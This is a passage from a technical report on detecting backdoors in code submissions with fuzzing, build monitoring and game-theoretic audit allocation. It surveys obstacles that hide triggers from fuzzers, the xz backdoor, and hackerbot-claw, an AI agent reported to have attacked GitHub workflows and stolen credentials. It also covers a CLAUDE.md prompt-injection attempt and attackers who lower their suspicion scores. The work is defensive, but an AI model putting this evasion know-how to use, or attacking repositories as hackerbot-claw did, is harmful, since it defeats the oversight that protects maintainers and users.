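| Changes to the project or its harness | 71 |
| Outside libraries counted in the coverage report | 47 |
| Some fuzz targets no longer built | 27 |
| Other | 19 |

A partial build failure is easy to miss. At the end of 2022, the encryption library OpenSSL stopped building in curl's fuzzing setup. Because some of curl's fuzz targets still built, the overall build didn't fail, and curl's fuzzing was ineffective for about a year before developers fixed the problem in early 2024. A submission to the affected code during that year could have passed fuzzing without any of its changed lines running.

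New features were the most common reason in the second group, with 29 cases. In Apache Arrow, a data-processing library, developers added faster versions of some routines for particular processors. The library runs the version that suits the machine, so the fuzzing servers never ran the versions meant for other processors.

### Patch coverage as a gate

Patch coverage shows whether the changed code was checked at all, but a percentage is a poor gate. In the sixty-line login change, ordinary passwords can execute every changed line except the backdoor, the `return True` that follows "marigold", and patch coverage is then 98%. The gate should therefore list the changed lines that never ran and the changed conditions that only went one way.

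The list has to start from the submission's changed lines, not the coverage report. Görz and colleagues explain that OSS-Fuzz counts only the lines left after the compiler removes code that no fuzz target can reach. A changed function that no target calls may therefore be missing from the report instead of appearing with 0% coverage. Any changed line that contains code but is missing from the report should count as unexecuted.

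Measuring coverage only on changed lines also avoids a distortion that affects whole-project figures. One project's coverage fell by 93% when its report began to include 42,000 lines of outside libraries alongside the project's own 255 lines.

Coverage measurement can fail without warning. OSS-Fuzz used to report coverage runs as successful even when they ran out of memory or time. The number of saved inputs for one sudo harness fell from about 12,000 to 21 in early 2023. The researchers have since worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to fix this.

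Good coverage can also come entirely from the seeds. In an example from the same study, the seeds cover 80% of a project, but an integrity check rejects every altered input. The coverage report looks good even though the fuzzer tests nothing new, so the gate should record how many new inputs the fuzzer saved and whether any of them reached the changed lines.

Görz and colleagues added several warnings to Fuzz Introspector, a tool that reports on fuzzing in OSS-Fuzz projects. It now warns when a fuzz target disappears or when coverage falls more than 5% below its 30-day high. A private pipeline could copy these warnings. In July 2025, 105 of 1,957 fuzz targets had one of the new warnings, while 1,665 were below 30% coverage, the threshold under which the tool already classified a target as blocked. Other targets in the same project may cover some of the missing code.

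A clean run that covers only part of the code should lower its suspicion score only a little. Kokkonis and colleagues measured average coverage of 32% on ordinary commits. At that coverage, a check that finds 90% of the backdoors in code it reaches has about a 29% chance of finding a given backdoor, so a clean run lowers a score of 3% to about 2.2%.

### What stops a search from finding the trigger

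Even when a check reaches the changed code, it may fail to satisfy the condition that activates a backdoor. Researchers study such conditions with "logic bombs", here meaning tiny test programs that each hide one branch behind one known obstacle. In *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017) built 62 of these programs in 12 classes and tried three tools on them. Angr solved 21, KLEE solved 9 and Triton solved 3. No tool solved any of the 23 programs that made up five of the classes.

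Extra time hardly helped. Raising the limit from one minute to five gave angr five more solutions and the other tools none, and raising it to half an hour changed nothing. These obstacles lower the ceiling of the detection curve, so adding hours is the wrong way to address them.

Newer tools do much better. In *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, Bouras and Mechtaev (2026) gave each tool 36 hours on 53 logic bombs and on source files from four real programs that parse structured input.

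| Tool | Logic bombs triggered, of 53 | Lines covered in the real programs |
|---|---|---|
| KLEE, three versions | 17 to 21 | 13% to 26% |
| ConcoLLMic, which relies on a language model instead of a solver | 33 to 35 | 7% to 8% |
| Gordian, which combines the two | 45 to 50 | 48% to 56% |

When the solver can't handle a piece of code, Bouras and Mechtaev's tool Gordian has a language model write a helper for it, such as a function that runs the calculation backwards. The solver deals with the remaining conditions, and Gordian then tries the resulting input on the original program, so a faulty helper can't produce a false success. Of 100 sampled attempts to run a calculation backwards, 45 led to an input that reached the target branch. The tool triggered up to 94% of the logic-bomb puzzles but left nearly half of the real code unexecuted, so a high score on logic bombs is weak evidence of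 how well a tool will work on a large program.

**Exact values.** A comparison with a fixed value, such as "marigold", rarely stops current fuzzers or solvers. AFL++ can split the comparison into smaller ones, and it can also trace which input bytes are being compared and insert the expected value there. If the branch still never runs, probably no input reached the comparison.

**Hashes and signatures.** A cryptographic hash is easy to compute and, in practice, impossible to reverse. A nearly correct input produces a hash unrelated to the right one, so the fuzzer has no partial match to build on. A digital signature is a similar obstacle because the program contains only a public key, which can verify a signature but not create one.

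Kokkonis and colleagues left the xz backdoor out of ROSA's benchmark because only someone with the attacker's private key can trigger it. Modern signature schemes are typically designed to make forgery take around $2^{128}$ attempts. A billion machines making 10,000 attempts a second each would need about $10^{18}$ years. A better fuzzer or language model won't shorten this unless the scheme has a flaw.

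Some conditions depend on the date, the machine's name, a file or a database. A fuzzer that varies only the program's input will take the same branch every time at such a condition. Symbolic execution has the same limitation unless someone configures the tool to treat the outside value as unknown. The three tools that Xu and colleagues tested failed on all 11 programs in the two classes that depend on such values.

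Engineering can remove much of this obstacle. In *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026) applied a symbolic executor to 5,406 functions from 11 Python web applications. It could run only 4.5% of them, because the others needed a database or a web framework. After an AI agent wrote a model of that environment, the executor could run 81%. The model covers only what the agent included, so a condition that depends on anything else can still go untested.

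**Long sequences.** A network server may respond differently only after a particular series of messages. With 20 types of message and a series of five, there are $20^5$, or 3.2 million, possibilities. If each correct message leads to new code, a fuzzer can build up the series one message at a time, in at most 100 attempts. Otherwise it has to guess the whole series, which takes up to nine hours at 100 sessions a second.

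Recorded sessions are good seeds for such programs, but they can become outdated. In open62541, a library for industrial communication, a change made the program stop early when it received a certain type of message. Many saved inputs relied on what happened after that message, so they tested much less after the change.

**Too many paths.** Fuzzing and concolic execution can make progress without covering every path, but they then can't rule out a harmful path among those they missed. Exhaustive exploration is rare even for single functions. In the experiment by Granberry and colleagues, the symbolic executor achieved it for only 3.6% of the functions. A rule requiring exhaustive exploration would reject almost every submission.

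### Recording "not examined"

A pipeline needs a third verdict besides "alarm" and "clean": "not examined", for changed code that the check didn't explore. The pipeline should apply this verdict to individual lines, because one submission can contain both explored and unexplored code.

| Result of the check | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The check crashed, or there is no coverage report | Not examined | Repair the set-up and run it again |
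| No harness reaches the changed lines | Not examined | Write a harness, or have a person review the lines |
| Some changed lines or outcomes never ran, for an ordinary reason | Not examined, for those parts | Add seeds or a test environment, or have a person review them |
| An obstacle with no clear purpose blocks changed code | Not examined, and a higher score | Ask for an explanation, a rewrite or both |
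| Every changed line and outcome ran, with no alarm | Clean, for this check | Lower the score according to the detection curve |

A missing harness should not raise the suspicion score by itself. If about two-thirds of the changed code in ordinary commits goes unexecuted, a monitor that treated unexecuted code as suspicious would flag most of a team's work.

The verdict creates work for reviewers. Suppose the team escalates 500 submissions a week, each with 61 changed lines, and the checks miss 68% of those lines. Reviewers would then have about 20,700 lines to read each week. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, that would take 69 hours, or nearly two full-time reviewers. Modern harnesses typically leave far fewer lines unexecuted, which is a strong argument for spending money on them.

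An escalated submission should stay on hold until someone has dealt with its unexamined lines. A low-scoring submission can merge after ordinary review, but the pipeline should keep a record of its unexamined lines so it can check them when a developer adds a harness that reaches them. Developers can also rank the recorded lines by potential harm to decide which harness to write next.

### Obstacles that serve no purpose

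An obstacle that blocks a fuzzer also leaves evidence. Kokkonis and colleagues point out that deliberately making code hard to reach can backfire, because projects publish coverage reports and the new, unexecuted code stands out in them. The table lists signs that a reviewer or monitor can look for.

| Obstacle | Evidence in the code or the run |
|---|---|
| Exact value | A constant that the change's description doesn't account for |
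| Hash or signature | A cryptographic call, then a branch that never runs |
| Time or environment | A read of the clock, the machine's name or a setting that the feature doesn't need |
| Long sequence | A stored value that affects behaviour much later and never changed during the run |
| Too many paths | Many unexplored paths when time ran out, in code with a simple task |

How much an obstacle matters depends on whether the code's purpose explains it. A signature check is expected in a program that installs updates but needs an explanation in a function that resizes images.

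A team can correct the score with the same odds formula it uses for other monitors. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of the team's test backdoors contain an unexplained obstacle, compared with 0.5% of ordinary submissions. Such an obstacle is 40 times as common among backdoors, so finding one raises a score of 0.1% to about 4%. Kokkonis and colleagues leave the detection of suspicious obstacles to future work, so a team has to measure its own rates.

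A reviewer can see what the blocked code does without finding the trigger. In an isolated test copy, an engineer can force the condition to succeed on any input and record the system calls that follow. For example, those calls would reveal whether the code behind an update check starts a command shell. This experiment doesn't show that anyone could reach the code in practice, and a crash may mean only that the program was in a state that never normally occurs.

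If the purpose remains unclear, the team should ask for a simpler version without the obstacle. An AI agent can rewrite sixty lines of its own code in minutes. The new version goes through the same checks as the original. If the author can't remove the obstacle or explain it, the team should refuse the change.

### Cryptography, licensing and networking

Some legitimate code consists largely of these obstacles. A licence check may verify a signature, read the date and identify the machine. Encryption code uses many one-way functions, and network code waits for long exchanges of messages. If 2% of 10,000 weekly submissions touch such code and the pipeline holds them all for review, reviewers get 200 extra cases a week. At 15 minutes each, these take 50 hours, nearly all of it spent on harmless changes.

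Code that a check cannot reach should still be tested, because it often decides who gets access. A good test is to ask the developer for an input that gets past the obstacle, such as an update signed with a test key, an expired licence or a recorded network session. Honest developers usually have such an input or can make one, since they need it to test their own work. The pipeline adds the input to the seeds and measures patch coverage again. Any line that still doesn't run stays on the list, because the input may not meet every condition needed to reach it. For example, a valid licence may pass the signature check but not meet a second condition behind it.

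The team can save these inputs for later submissions, along with test keys and a clock that the harness can set. The first change to a licensing module may take an hour of a reviewer's time, but later changes go through the same fuzzing as any other code. A reviewer has to look again only when a change adds a new obstacle or the saved inputs no longer get past an old one.

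## Checking build scripts, tests and configuration

A fuzzer runs the compiled program on generated inputs, so it doesn't test what a submission does while a machine is building, testing or deploying the code. Suppose a submission doesn't change `login` but adds a line to the build script that sends the build machine's passwords to an outside address. The compiled program is the same as before, so even a month of fuzzing would not reveal the theft. A build script can also be written to alter the program only in the official release build, in which case the copy that the fuzzer tests is clean.

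Pappas and Gazzillo (2026) point out in *Build Code is Still Code* that the usual security checkers for C projects also ignore the build system and analyse only program code, and that a poisoned build can switch those checkers off.

The cases below are real, deliberate attacks, so they are closer to the backdoor problem than most fuzzing evidence is. But hardly anyone has measured how well the matching checks work, and most of the costs given here are estimates.

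### Where to look

| Kind of file | When it acts | What deserves attention |
|---|---|---|
| Build scripts | During compilation and packaging | Steps that read test data, contact the network or turn off a protection |
| Test data | When a test or build script reads it | Binary files that come without the program that generated them |
| Workflow definitions, and the scripts they call | When somebody opens or comments on a submission | Code from the submission running with the repository's own permissions |
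| Dependency lists | When the build downloads packages | New packages, new versions, new download addresses |
| Container files, which describe the environment a program runs in | When the environment is built or deployed | A different base image, extra downloads, wider privileges |
| Instruction files for coding agents | When an agent starts work in the repository | Orders to commit, approve or ignore other rules |
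| Fuzzing configuration | At every fuzzing run | Removed harnesses, disabled features, a new contact address |

### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 the developer Andres Freund found a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression package used across Linux. On affected systems, the backdoor let the holder of one private key run commands through SSH, the standard program for remote login, without logging in. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces it to a contributor called Jia Tan, whose first patch, sent in October 2021, was harmless, and who was merging changes directly by the end of 2022.

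The attacker split the backdoor between the repository and the release archive, the bundle of source code that Linux distributions download and build. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added binary test files to the repository, two of which held most of the malicious code, disguised. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, whose release archive contained a build file that the repository lacked. During the build, this file extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to the compression library. Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, wrote in Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024) that the test files are harmless without the trigger code, which was never in the repository.

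Both parts looked normal. The project's documentation had long said that many test files were made by hand and had no other source, and release archives for this kind of project routinely contain generated build files that aren't in the repository. Jia Tan had even added the build file's name to the list of files for version control to ignore. Collin, who later reviewed the commits one by one, judged that entry correct because the standard tools generate that file and several others. But the file's contents revealed the tampering. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the malicious line isn't in the original version of the build file, which xz had copied from another project.

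A check for unused test files could have missed both of these files. Freund wrote that version 5.6.0 didn't use them for any tests, but Tukaani's review notes that the test script picks up files by name pattern, so every added file automatically gets a decompression test. Asking for the program that generated the files would have been a better check, and Collin's review now mentions a generator program as part of adding proper replacements.

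Jia Tan also used the build configuration to sabotage support for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do. The build checks for Landlock by compiling a tiny program. A stray full stop made that program invalid, so the check always failed and the build left Landlock out. The compiler error looked the same as on an old system without Landlock. Comparing the features each build detects with those detected by the previous build would expose a change like this in seconds.

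Jia Tan's commit record would not have helped a monitor. Most of Jia Tan's commits in Collin's review are marked as fine, and removing the malicious files from the history would have required dropping only eight commits.

Freund found the backdoor because SSH logins on a test system were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and a memory-checking tool reported errors in the library. He notified Debian on 28 March, 33 days after the release. By then the compromised library had reached development and pre-release versions of several distributions.

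### The change to xz's fuzzing

The attacker had also changed how OSS-Fuzz tested xz. In March 2023, Jia Tan became xz's main contact for OSS-Fuzz, with Collin's approval. In June, an account called Hans Jansen contributed patches that used ifunc, a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function when a program starts. The backdoor later used ifunc to take control. In July, Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to turn ifunc off in the fuzzing build, saying it conflicted with a sanitizer.

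*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened to that request. A bot labelled it "ready to merge" because Jia Tan was a listed contact with earlier contributions, and it was soon approved. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their project OSS-Fuzz tests.

Lins and colleagues treat the request as a way to avoid detection, while the *Timeline* allows that it may have been innocent on its own. The request probably mattered less than it appears. The build file was only in the release archive, and the hidden script injected the backdoor only when building a Debian or RPM package, the two main Linux package formats. A fuzzing build made from the repository would therefore have been clean with ifunc on or off. Even a fuzzer that had the compromised library would have needed the attacker's private key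 to trigger the backdoor.

A team should still escalate a request like this one. It removed fuzzing from a mechanism that the attacker needed later, and its approval relied on the requester's reputation. Escalation alone might not have stopped it, since a reviewer would have found a plausible technical reason for the change. A stricter reviewer could have accepted that reason but recorded the ifunc code as "not examined", which would have kept it on a list of code still to be checked.

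### Hackerbot-claw

In late February 2026, hackerbot-claw, the account whose pull requests BewAIre flagged at Datadog, began attacking the workflows of public repositories that used GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In the advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, Robinson (2026) rated the severity as high and warned that the campaign was running code and stealing credentials.

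Hamsen and colleagues count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories in the account's activity log. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, names seven targets and says in one place that the attacker ran code in four of them, and in another that it was six. Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells protection for these workflows, but the post links its claims to build logs.

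In most of these cases, a workflow with access to the repository's credentials ran code or processed names taken from a stranger's submission. The table shows where the harmful part was.

| Target | Harmful part | Trace it left |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a directory of software | Script that checks submissions for quality | The step took 5 minutes 37 seconds, far longer than usual |
| Akri, a cloud project | Script that updates version numbers | A download command at the top of the script |
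| A Microsoft project | Name of the branch | A step that should take milliseconds took 2 minutes 38 seconds |
| A Datadog scanner | Name of a documentation file | A gap of about 2.5 minutes in the log |
| ambient-code, a development platform | Instruction file for the AI reviewer | A warning from the reviewer |
| Trivy, a security scanner | Definition of a set-up step | The step took over 5 minutes |

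The Microsoft submission changed a single character of a configuration file, and the attack was in the branch name. A monitor that receives only the edited lines can't catch this, so it should also receive the branch and file names and the submission's title and comments. Step times are also useful. The build service already records them, and comparing them takes very little compute.

Trivy suffered the most damage. Nineteen minutes after the malicious run, the attacker used a stolen access token to push a change directly. The attacker then used the same token to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a suspicious extension for a code editor. At Datadog, the attacker also ran code and pushed a harmless branch, but organisation-wide rules protected the main branch and release tags, and the workflow held no important secrets.

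These attacks run before anyone has decided whether to merge, so the defence is to run workflows on outside submissions with no secrets and minimal permissions, and to take the workflow and its scripts from the trusted branch. An analyser such as zizmor can search workflow files for the dangerous patterns in advance. It will also flag workflows that legitimately need their permissions, so somebody has to review the warnings once and record the exceptions.

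There may also have been an early warning. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* reports that the company saw the payloads in the attacker's copies of the repositories while the attacker was still preparing. The company also found a throwaway account that had been used to try the same technique a month earlier, though the evidence on that account's purpose is mixed.

### Instructions for agents

In the ambient-code attack, the attacker replaced the contents of `CLAUDE.md`, a file that the coding agent Claude Code reads as trusted background on a project, with instructions to commit an unauthorised change and post a fake approval. The agent noticed the attack and refused both times. It also only had permission to view and comment, so it couldn't have made the commit even if it had tried.

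Teams shouldn't count on a model to resist manipulation. According to Anthropic figures cited by Hamsen and colleagues, an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of manipulating Claude Opus 4.6. For Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, the chance is 58.4% with ten attempts. The monitor that reads every submission is likely to be a small model, so the pipeline should treat its output as untrusted too. Every edit to an instruction file needs an owner's approval, and an agent reviewing a submission should load these files from the trusted branch.

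### Dependencies

A one-line change to a dependency list may bring in thousands of lines of outside code. In May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of node-ipc, a JavaScript package. Doutre and colleagues report that BewAIre detected it within five minutes and that Datadog warned customers less than 50 minutes after publication.

BewAIre compares the new version of a package with the previous one, so it analyzes only the code that the upgrade adds. It stores each verdict so that it doesn't analyze the same package twice. It detected 95.5% of the packages in Datadog's own collection of confirmed malicious packages.

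A team that doesn't run such a scanner can still benefit from other people's scans by waiting a day before it adopts new versions. A day would have been long enough for node-ipc but not for xz. Urgent security fixes need an exception, but the team needs to check each one properly because an attacker can describe any update as urgent.

### Recording the build

The most general check is to run the build on an isolated, disposable machine and record the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. *Bomfather* (2025) describes a tool that records every file access in the operating system's kernel, so the record doesn't depend on the build tool's own logs.

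For xz 5.6.0, such a record could have shown a compression library's build reading files from the test folder and passing the result to a command shell. But the recorded build has to be the one that makes the shipped product. The hidden script injected its code only into Debian and RPM packages, so an ordinary developer build would have revealed less.

A build's raw record is hard to judge on its own. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) sorts normal and malicious behaviour into the same categories, such as installing packages, running scripts and contacting outside servers. Comparing the record with the previous build's and reviewing only the differences is much easier. If a build contacted three addresses last week and contacts those three and a fourth today, the reviewer only has to explain the fourth.

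Practitioners quoted in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) favour comparing builds with past ones, but say that an experienced developer still has to judge each difference. They also discussed keeping all build data for the life of a project. At 10 megabytes per record, 10,000 builds a week would produce about 5 terabytes a year, so most teams would want to store only the differences after a few months.

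False alarms usually come from new dependencies and compiler updates, which change many builds at once. A team can update the compiler in a separate submission and approve the resulting record as the new baseline.

Pappas and Gazzillo propose going further by giving each development phase explicit permissions for what it may read and do. If the compile phase is not allowed to read test data, the build stops when a script tries to, so nobody has to spot the attempt in a log.

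### Building twice

A build is reproducible if two builds of the same source give bit-for-bit identical files. If a team builds on two machines and the results differ, something other than the source has affected one of the builds. This comparison catches tampering on a build machine, such as the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders altered a network-management product during its build.

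Comparing builds from two machines wouldn't have caught the xz backdoor, because both machines would have built from the same compromised archive and produced matching files.

*Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) found that none of the nine companies it studied had fully implemented reproducible builds, because of the time and resources needed to build more than once. Build monitoring was also among the least adopted practices. Timestamps often cause false alarms, and they also made Klooster and colleagues' checksums ineffective on SQLite and libxml2. Removing timestamps can take days of engineering per project, but a team has to do it only once.

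### Comparing the archive with the repository

Comparing the xz release archive with the repository reveals the tampering. A simple script can list every file that is in one but not the other, in about a minute per release. If a project has generated build files, the list will be long and almost all the files on it will be harmless. The team can shorten it by regenerating those files with the same tool versions and by comparing copied files with their originals. The second check flags the altered xz build file.

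Google's OSS Rebuild does something similar at scale. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) explains that the tool works out how a published package was built, rebuilds it from the public source and compares the two versions after removing harmless differences, such as those from file compression. If the published package contains code that isn't in the repository, OSS Rebuild does not certify it. The tool also monitors the build, and Suozzo argues that even backdoors like the one in xz often cause unusual behaviour there. The announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates. At launch, OSS Rebuild covered Python, JavaScript and Rust packages, but not C libraries like xz.

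Lily, the fuzzing tool by Kokkonis and colleagues, complements this, but only for backdoors that a fuzzer can trigger.

A team can also avoid the archive by building from the repository, but it then has to install and run the tools that generate the missing files. Arch Linux made this switch for xz on the day Freund reported the backdoor, and Haiku, another operating system, did so two days later.

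### Edits to tests and fuzzing settings

Any edit that changes what the pipeline tests should automatically go to a person, whatever its suspicion score. This rule should cover deleted or disabled tests, new binary test data, and any change to harnesses, seeds, sanitizers or fuzzing contacts. It cannot cover every test edit, because coding agents add tests to a large share of their submissions.

Most of these edits will be routine maintenance. To speed up the review, the pipeline can run the short fuzzing check with both the old and new settings and list the lines that only the old settings reached. If the list is empty, the review takes a minute or two. If the old settings no longer work, the author should explain what replaces the lost coverage.

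The table gives rough costs for a ten-minute build, at the same prices for machines and engineers as before.

| Check | Cost | What it catches | Usual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded build, compared with the last one | 8 cents, plus storage | Unexpected files, programs and connections | New dependencies, compiler updates |
| Second build on another machine | 8 cents, after days of preparation | Tampering on one build machine | Timestamps, compression |
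| Archive against repository | About a cent per release | Code that bypassed the repository | Generated build files |
| Automatic escalation of test and fuzzing edits | About $5 of a reviewer's time | Disabled checks, unexplained binary data | Routine maintenance |
| Workflow analyser | Well under a cent | Excessive permissions, unsafe use of outside text | Workflows that need their permissions |

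### A separate score and a separate queue

Build scripts, tests and configuration files need their own suspicion score because the risk models for program code were trained on flaws in program code. A new line in a build script has no complicated logic, so those models may rate it safer than an average edit. The monitor should check other things, such as whether the change affects what runs automatically, what permissions it runs with, or what gets tested. The harm level should be set at the top of the scale, since a build machine handles every part of the product.

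The team should also use the score differently here, to decide which alarms a person examines first and how closely. More hours of fuzzing raise the chance of finding a backdoor, but a recorded build takes ten minutes and repeating it under the same conditions adds almost nothing. If 800 of a week's 10,000 submissions touch these files, building them all takes 133 machine-hours and costs about $64, so machine time doesn't need rationing. If 5% of the builds show an unexplained difference, reviewers get 40 alarms, and checking them at ten minutes each costs about $400.

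One machine could handle the 800 builds at 79% load, but the average wait would be about 38 minutes by the earlier queueing formula. A second machine would cut the wait to about two minutes. If builds shared the seven-machine fuzzing queue from the section on costs, a ten-minute build would wait over an hour behind two-hour searches. Pooling machines works well for checks of similar length, but it makes short checks wait for long ones.

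A submission that changes both program code and build files goes through both queues, and the recorded build should come first. If the build is compromised, the fuzzer may be testing a different program from the one the team will ship. The fuzzing run should use the settings from the trusted branch until somebody approves the new ones.

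## When the attacker knows the allocation rule

The earlier division of hours treats a suspicion score as a fixed property of a submission. But an attacker planting a backdoor can study the rule, or infer it from which changes the pipeline delays, and then submit a change that the rule won't flag. Game theorists model this as a game in which the defender commits to a rule first and the attacker picks the best reply.

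Their work deals with deliberate attackers, but not with code. It consists of theorems and of simulations based on network alerts, hospital records and credit applications. The answers below to split changes and flooded queues are based on arithmetic and haven't been tested.

### Why some checks have to be random

In an inspection game, an inspector decides whether to inspect while another person decides whether to break a rule. If the inspector always inspects, the other person obeys the rule and the inspections are wasted effort, but once the inspector stops, the violations start. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that no fixed pair of choices is stable in such a game, and that in its only equilibrium both sides choose at random.

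In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) studied an inspector with a few inspections to spread over many periods. Suppose there are two inspections for ten days, and the violator would lose as much by being caught as they would gain from an undetected violation. The inspector should then inspect on the first day with probability 10/56, or about 18%. The probabilities for later days depend only on how many days and inspections remain, not on how many violations the inspector has missed, so the method suits a team that can't know what it has missed.

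### A class that nobody searches

In the earlier week with 1,000 submissions and 500 machine-hours, the formula leaves the 890 submissions in the lowest class, those with a score of 0.1%, unsearched, so an attacker who can get a change into that class would have it go unsearched too.

The reserved share puts this attacker at some risk. Suppose the team sets aside 100 of its 500 hours for the lowest class and runs four-hour checks on 25 submissions chosen at random. Each submission has a 2.8% chance of selection, and a four-hour check finds 86% of backdoors, so the team catches this attacker 2.4% of the time. If the team instead spreads the same 100 hours over all 890 submissions, each gets about 0.11 hours, and the team catches the attacker 5.5% of the time. Spreading the hours works better because, under the simple detection curve, the chance of finding a backdoor rises fastest in the first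 minutes of a search.

| Hours reserved | Expected catches in the two higher classes | Chance of catching the attacker, four-hour checks | Chance of catching the attacker, equal time for all 890 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.86 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| 200 | 1.65 | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| 300 | 1.45 | 7.3% | 15.5% |

Taking the first 100 hours from other searches loses few catches, because those searches had nearly finished their useful work. The reserve also catches a few backdoors that would have been in the lowest class anyway. Overall, a reserve of 100 hours spread over the whole class raises the average number of catches if at least one backdoor in six comes from somebody who can choose that class. With four-hour checks, the threshold is nearly one in two. A team that expects mostly careless attackers therefore gives up some catches on average to insure against attackers who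 can choose the class.

If each check takes 20 minutes to set up, the team can't spread the reserve thinly over 890 checks, because set-up alone would take 297 hours, three times the whole reserve. The best length is then about an hour per check, which lets the team check 75 submissions and catch the attacker 3.3% of the time. But an attacker who knows that every reserved check lasts exactly an hour has a reason to prefer a slow trigger, like the one in SQLite3, so the team should vary the length at random and let a few checks run overnight.

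### Scores that the attacker can move

An attacker who can choose any score will pick whichever class gets the least time. If checks need no set-up, equal time for every submission is therefore the best guarantee. Each of the 1,000 submissions gets half an hour, and the team catches the attacker 22% of the time. Any other division of the 500 hours gives some submissions less than half an hour, and the attacker will choose a score that puts them in that group. If each submission needs 20 minutes of set-up, the equal split catches the attacker only 8% of the time, while checking 375 randomly chosen submissions for an hour each after set-up catches the attacker about 15% of the time.

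Most attackers have less freedom than this. Suppose an attacker can reduce a score at most tenfold. A change that would have scored 10% then scores 1% and still gets a four-hour search that succeeds 87% of the time, but one that would have scored 1% drops into the class that gets no search. The score is useful only to the extent that the attacker can't change it, so the team needs to know how far an attacker can lower it compared with the gap between its classes.

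Frankel and Kartik (2019) model this idea in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. A decision-maker observes a number $x$, such as a credit score, and sets an outcome $y = \beta x + \beta_0$. People shift $x$ in their own favour, and they shift it further when $\beta$ is large because the outcome then depends more on $x$.

In their illustration, the data justify $\beta = 1$ when nobody manipulates the number. If the decision-maker keeps refitting the rule as people react to it, $\beta$ settles at 0.7. The best choice is lower still, say 0.6, even though the data collected under that rule would justify 0.75. Giving the number less weight than the data justify reduces manipulation, which makes the number more informative.

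Frankel and Kartik present this as a qualitative point from a deliberately simple model, so a team can't use it to calculate how much weight to remove. It is still a reason not to retrain a monitor on the latest attacks and then trust it fully. It also suggests giving more weight to the parts of a score that are hard for an attacker to change. For example, an attacker can easily reword a description, but a change meant to let people in has to affect the login process somehow.

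### Making every target equally unattractive

Audit games add punishment to the inspection problem. In the model by Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, a defender such as a hospital can inspect one of several targets. The defender announces a probability $p_i$ for each target and a punishment $x$. The attacker's expected payoff from target $i$ is

$$p_i\,(A_i - x) + (1 - p_i)\,U_i,$$

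where $A_i$ is the attacker's payoff, before punishment, if the defender inspects the target, and $U_i$ is the payoff if not. Harsh punishment also costs the defender something, for instance when fear of it makes hospital staff less productive. Allowing for this makes the best policy much harder to compute, and the main result is an efficient method that comes as close to it as the defender likes.

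In the solution, all targets that receive any inspection are generally equally attractive to the attacker. The other targets receive none because, even uninspected, they are no more attractive than the inspected ones. The formula for dividing hours instead equalises the value to the team of one more hour on each submission. The two methods agree only if attackers don't respond to the rule.

A later paper, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), allows several inspection resources, each of which can examine only some of the targets. This setup is closer to a pipeline that divides work between fuzzers and reviewers.

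Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, give the inspection probabilities directly for people who may make false claims, such as benefit applicants. To hold the gain from a false claim down to $u$, the auditor should check claims of type $k$ with probability

$$\frac{\text{payment}_k - u}{\text{penalty}_k}.$$

The same arithmetic works for code if the probability is the chance of catching a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor is worth 1 unit to an attacker in a report template, 10 in customer records and 100 in the login code, and an attacker who is caught gets nothing. To keep the attacker's expected gain to at most 5 units wherever the backdoor is placed, the team needs to catch 50% of backdoors in customer records, 95% in the login code and none in templates. If a caught attacker also lost as much as the backdoor was worth, 25% and 47.5% would be enough for customer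 records and the login code.

Penalties are therefore the weak point when a team applies these results. An employee who plants a backdoor risks being fired and prosecuted. An outsider with a week-old account risks only that account, and someone who misleads another person's coding agent may risk nothing. The team can't count on deterring many attackers, so it has to rely on catching backdoors.

### Hospital records and network alerts

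Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, tested such a game on alerts about hospital staff opening patients' records. The system at Vanderbilt University Medical Center raised more than 30,000 alerts on a working day. In the game, the auditor commits to a random order of alert types and a cap on the audit budget for each type. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case exactly in reasonable time, so they approximated it.

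In simulations based on 28 working days of logs, no violation was profitable for any employee once the auditor could check 90 alerts, less than a quarter of the average number of alerts. Always checking the most damaging type of violation first did very poorly because employees could predict the order. A second test, on 1,000 credit applications, gave similar results.

The deterrence depends on payoffs that Yan and colleagues chose themselves and call ad hoc. The most tempting violation was worth 27 units and cost 1 to attempt, with a penalty of 15. By their formula, attempting it is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 62%, or 96% if there is no penalty.

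Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, assume a better-informed attacker, who knows the defender's policy, the current alerts and all past inspections, but not which alerts the defender will pick to inspect next. The defender learns a random policy by repeatedly playing against simulated attackers.

They tested it with Suricata, an open-source program that watches network traffic for intrusions. The simulated network produced about 91,800 harmless alerts every half-hour, and the defender could inspect around 1,000 of them. The learned policy did 50% better than dividing the budget evenly among alert types, which in turn did much better than using Suricata's own priority levels.

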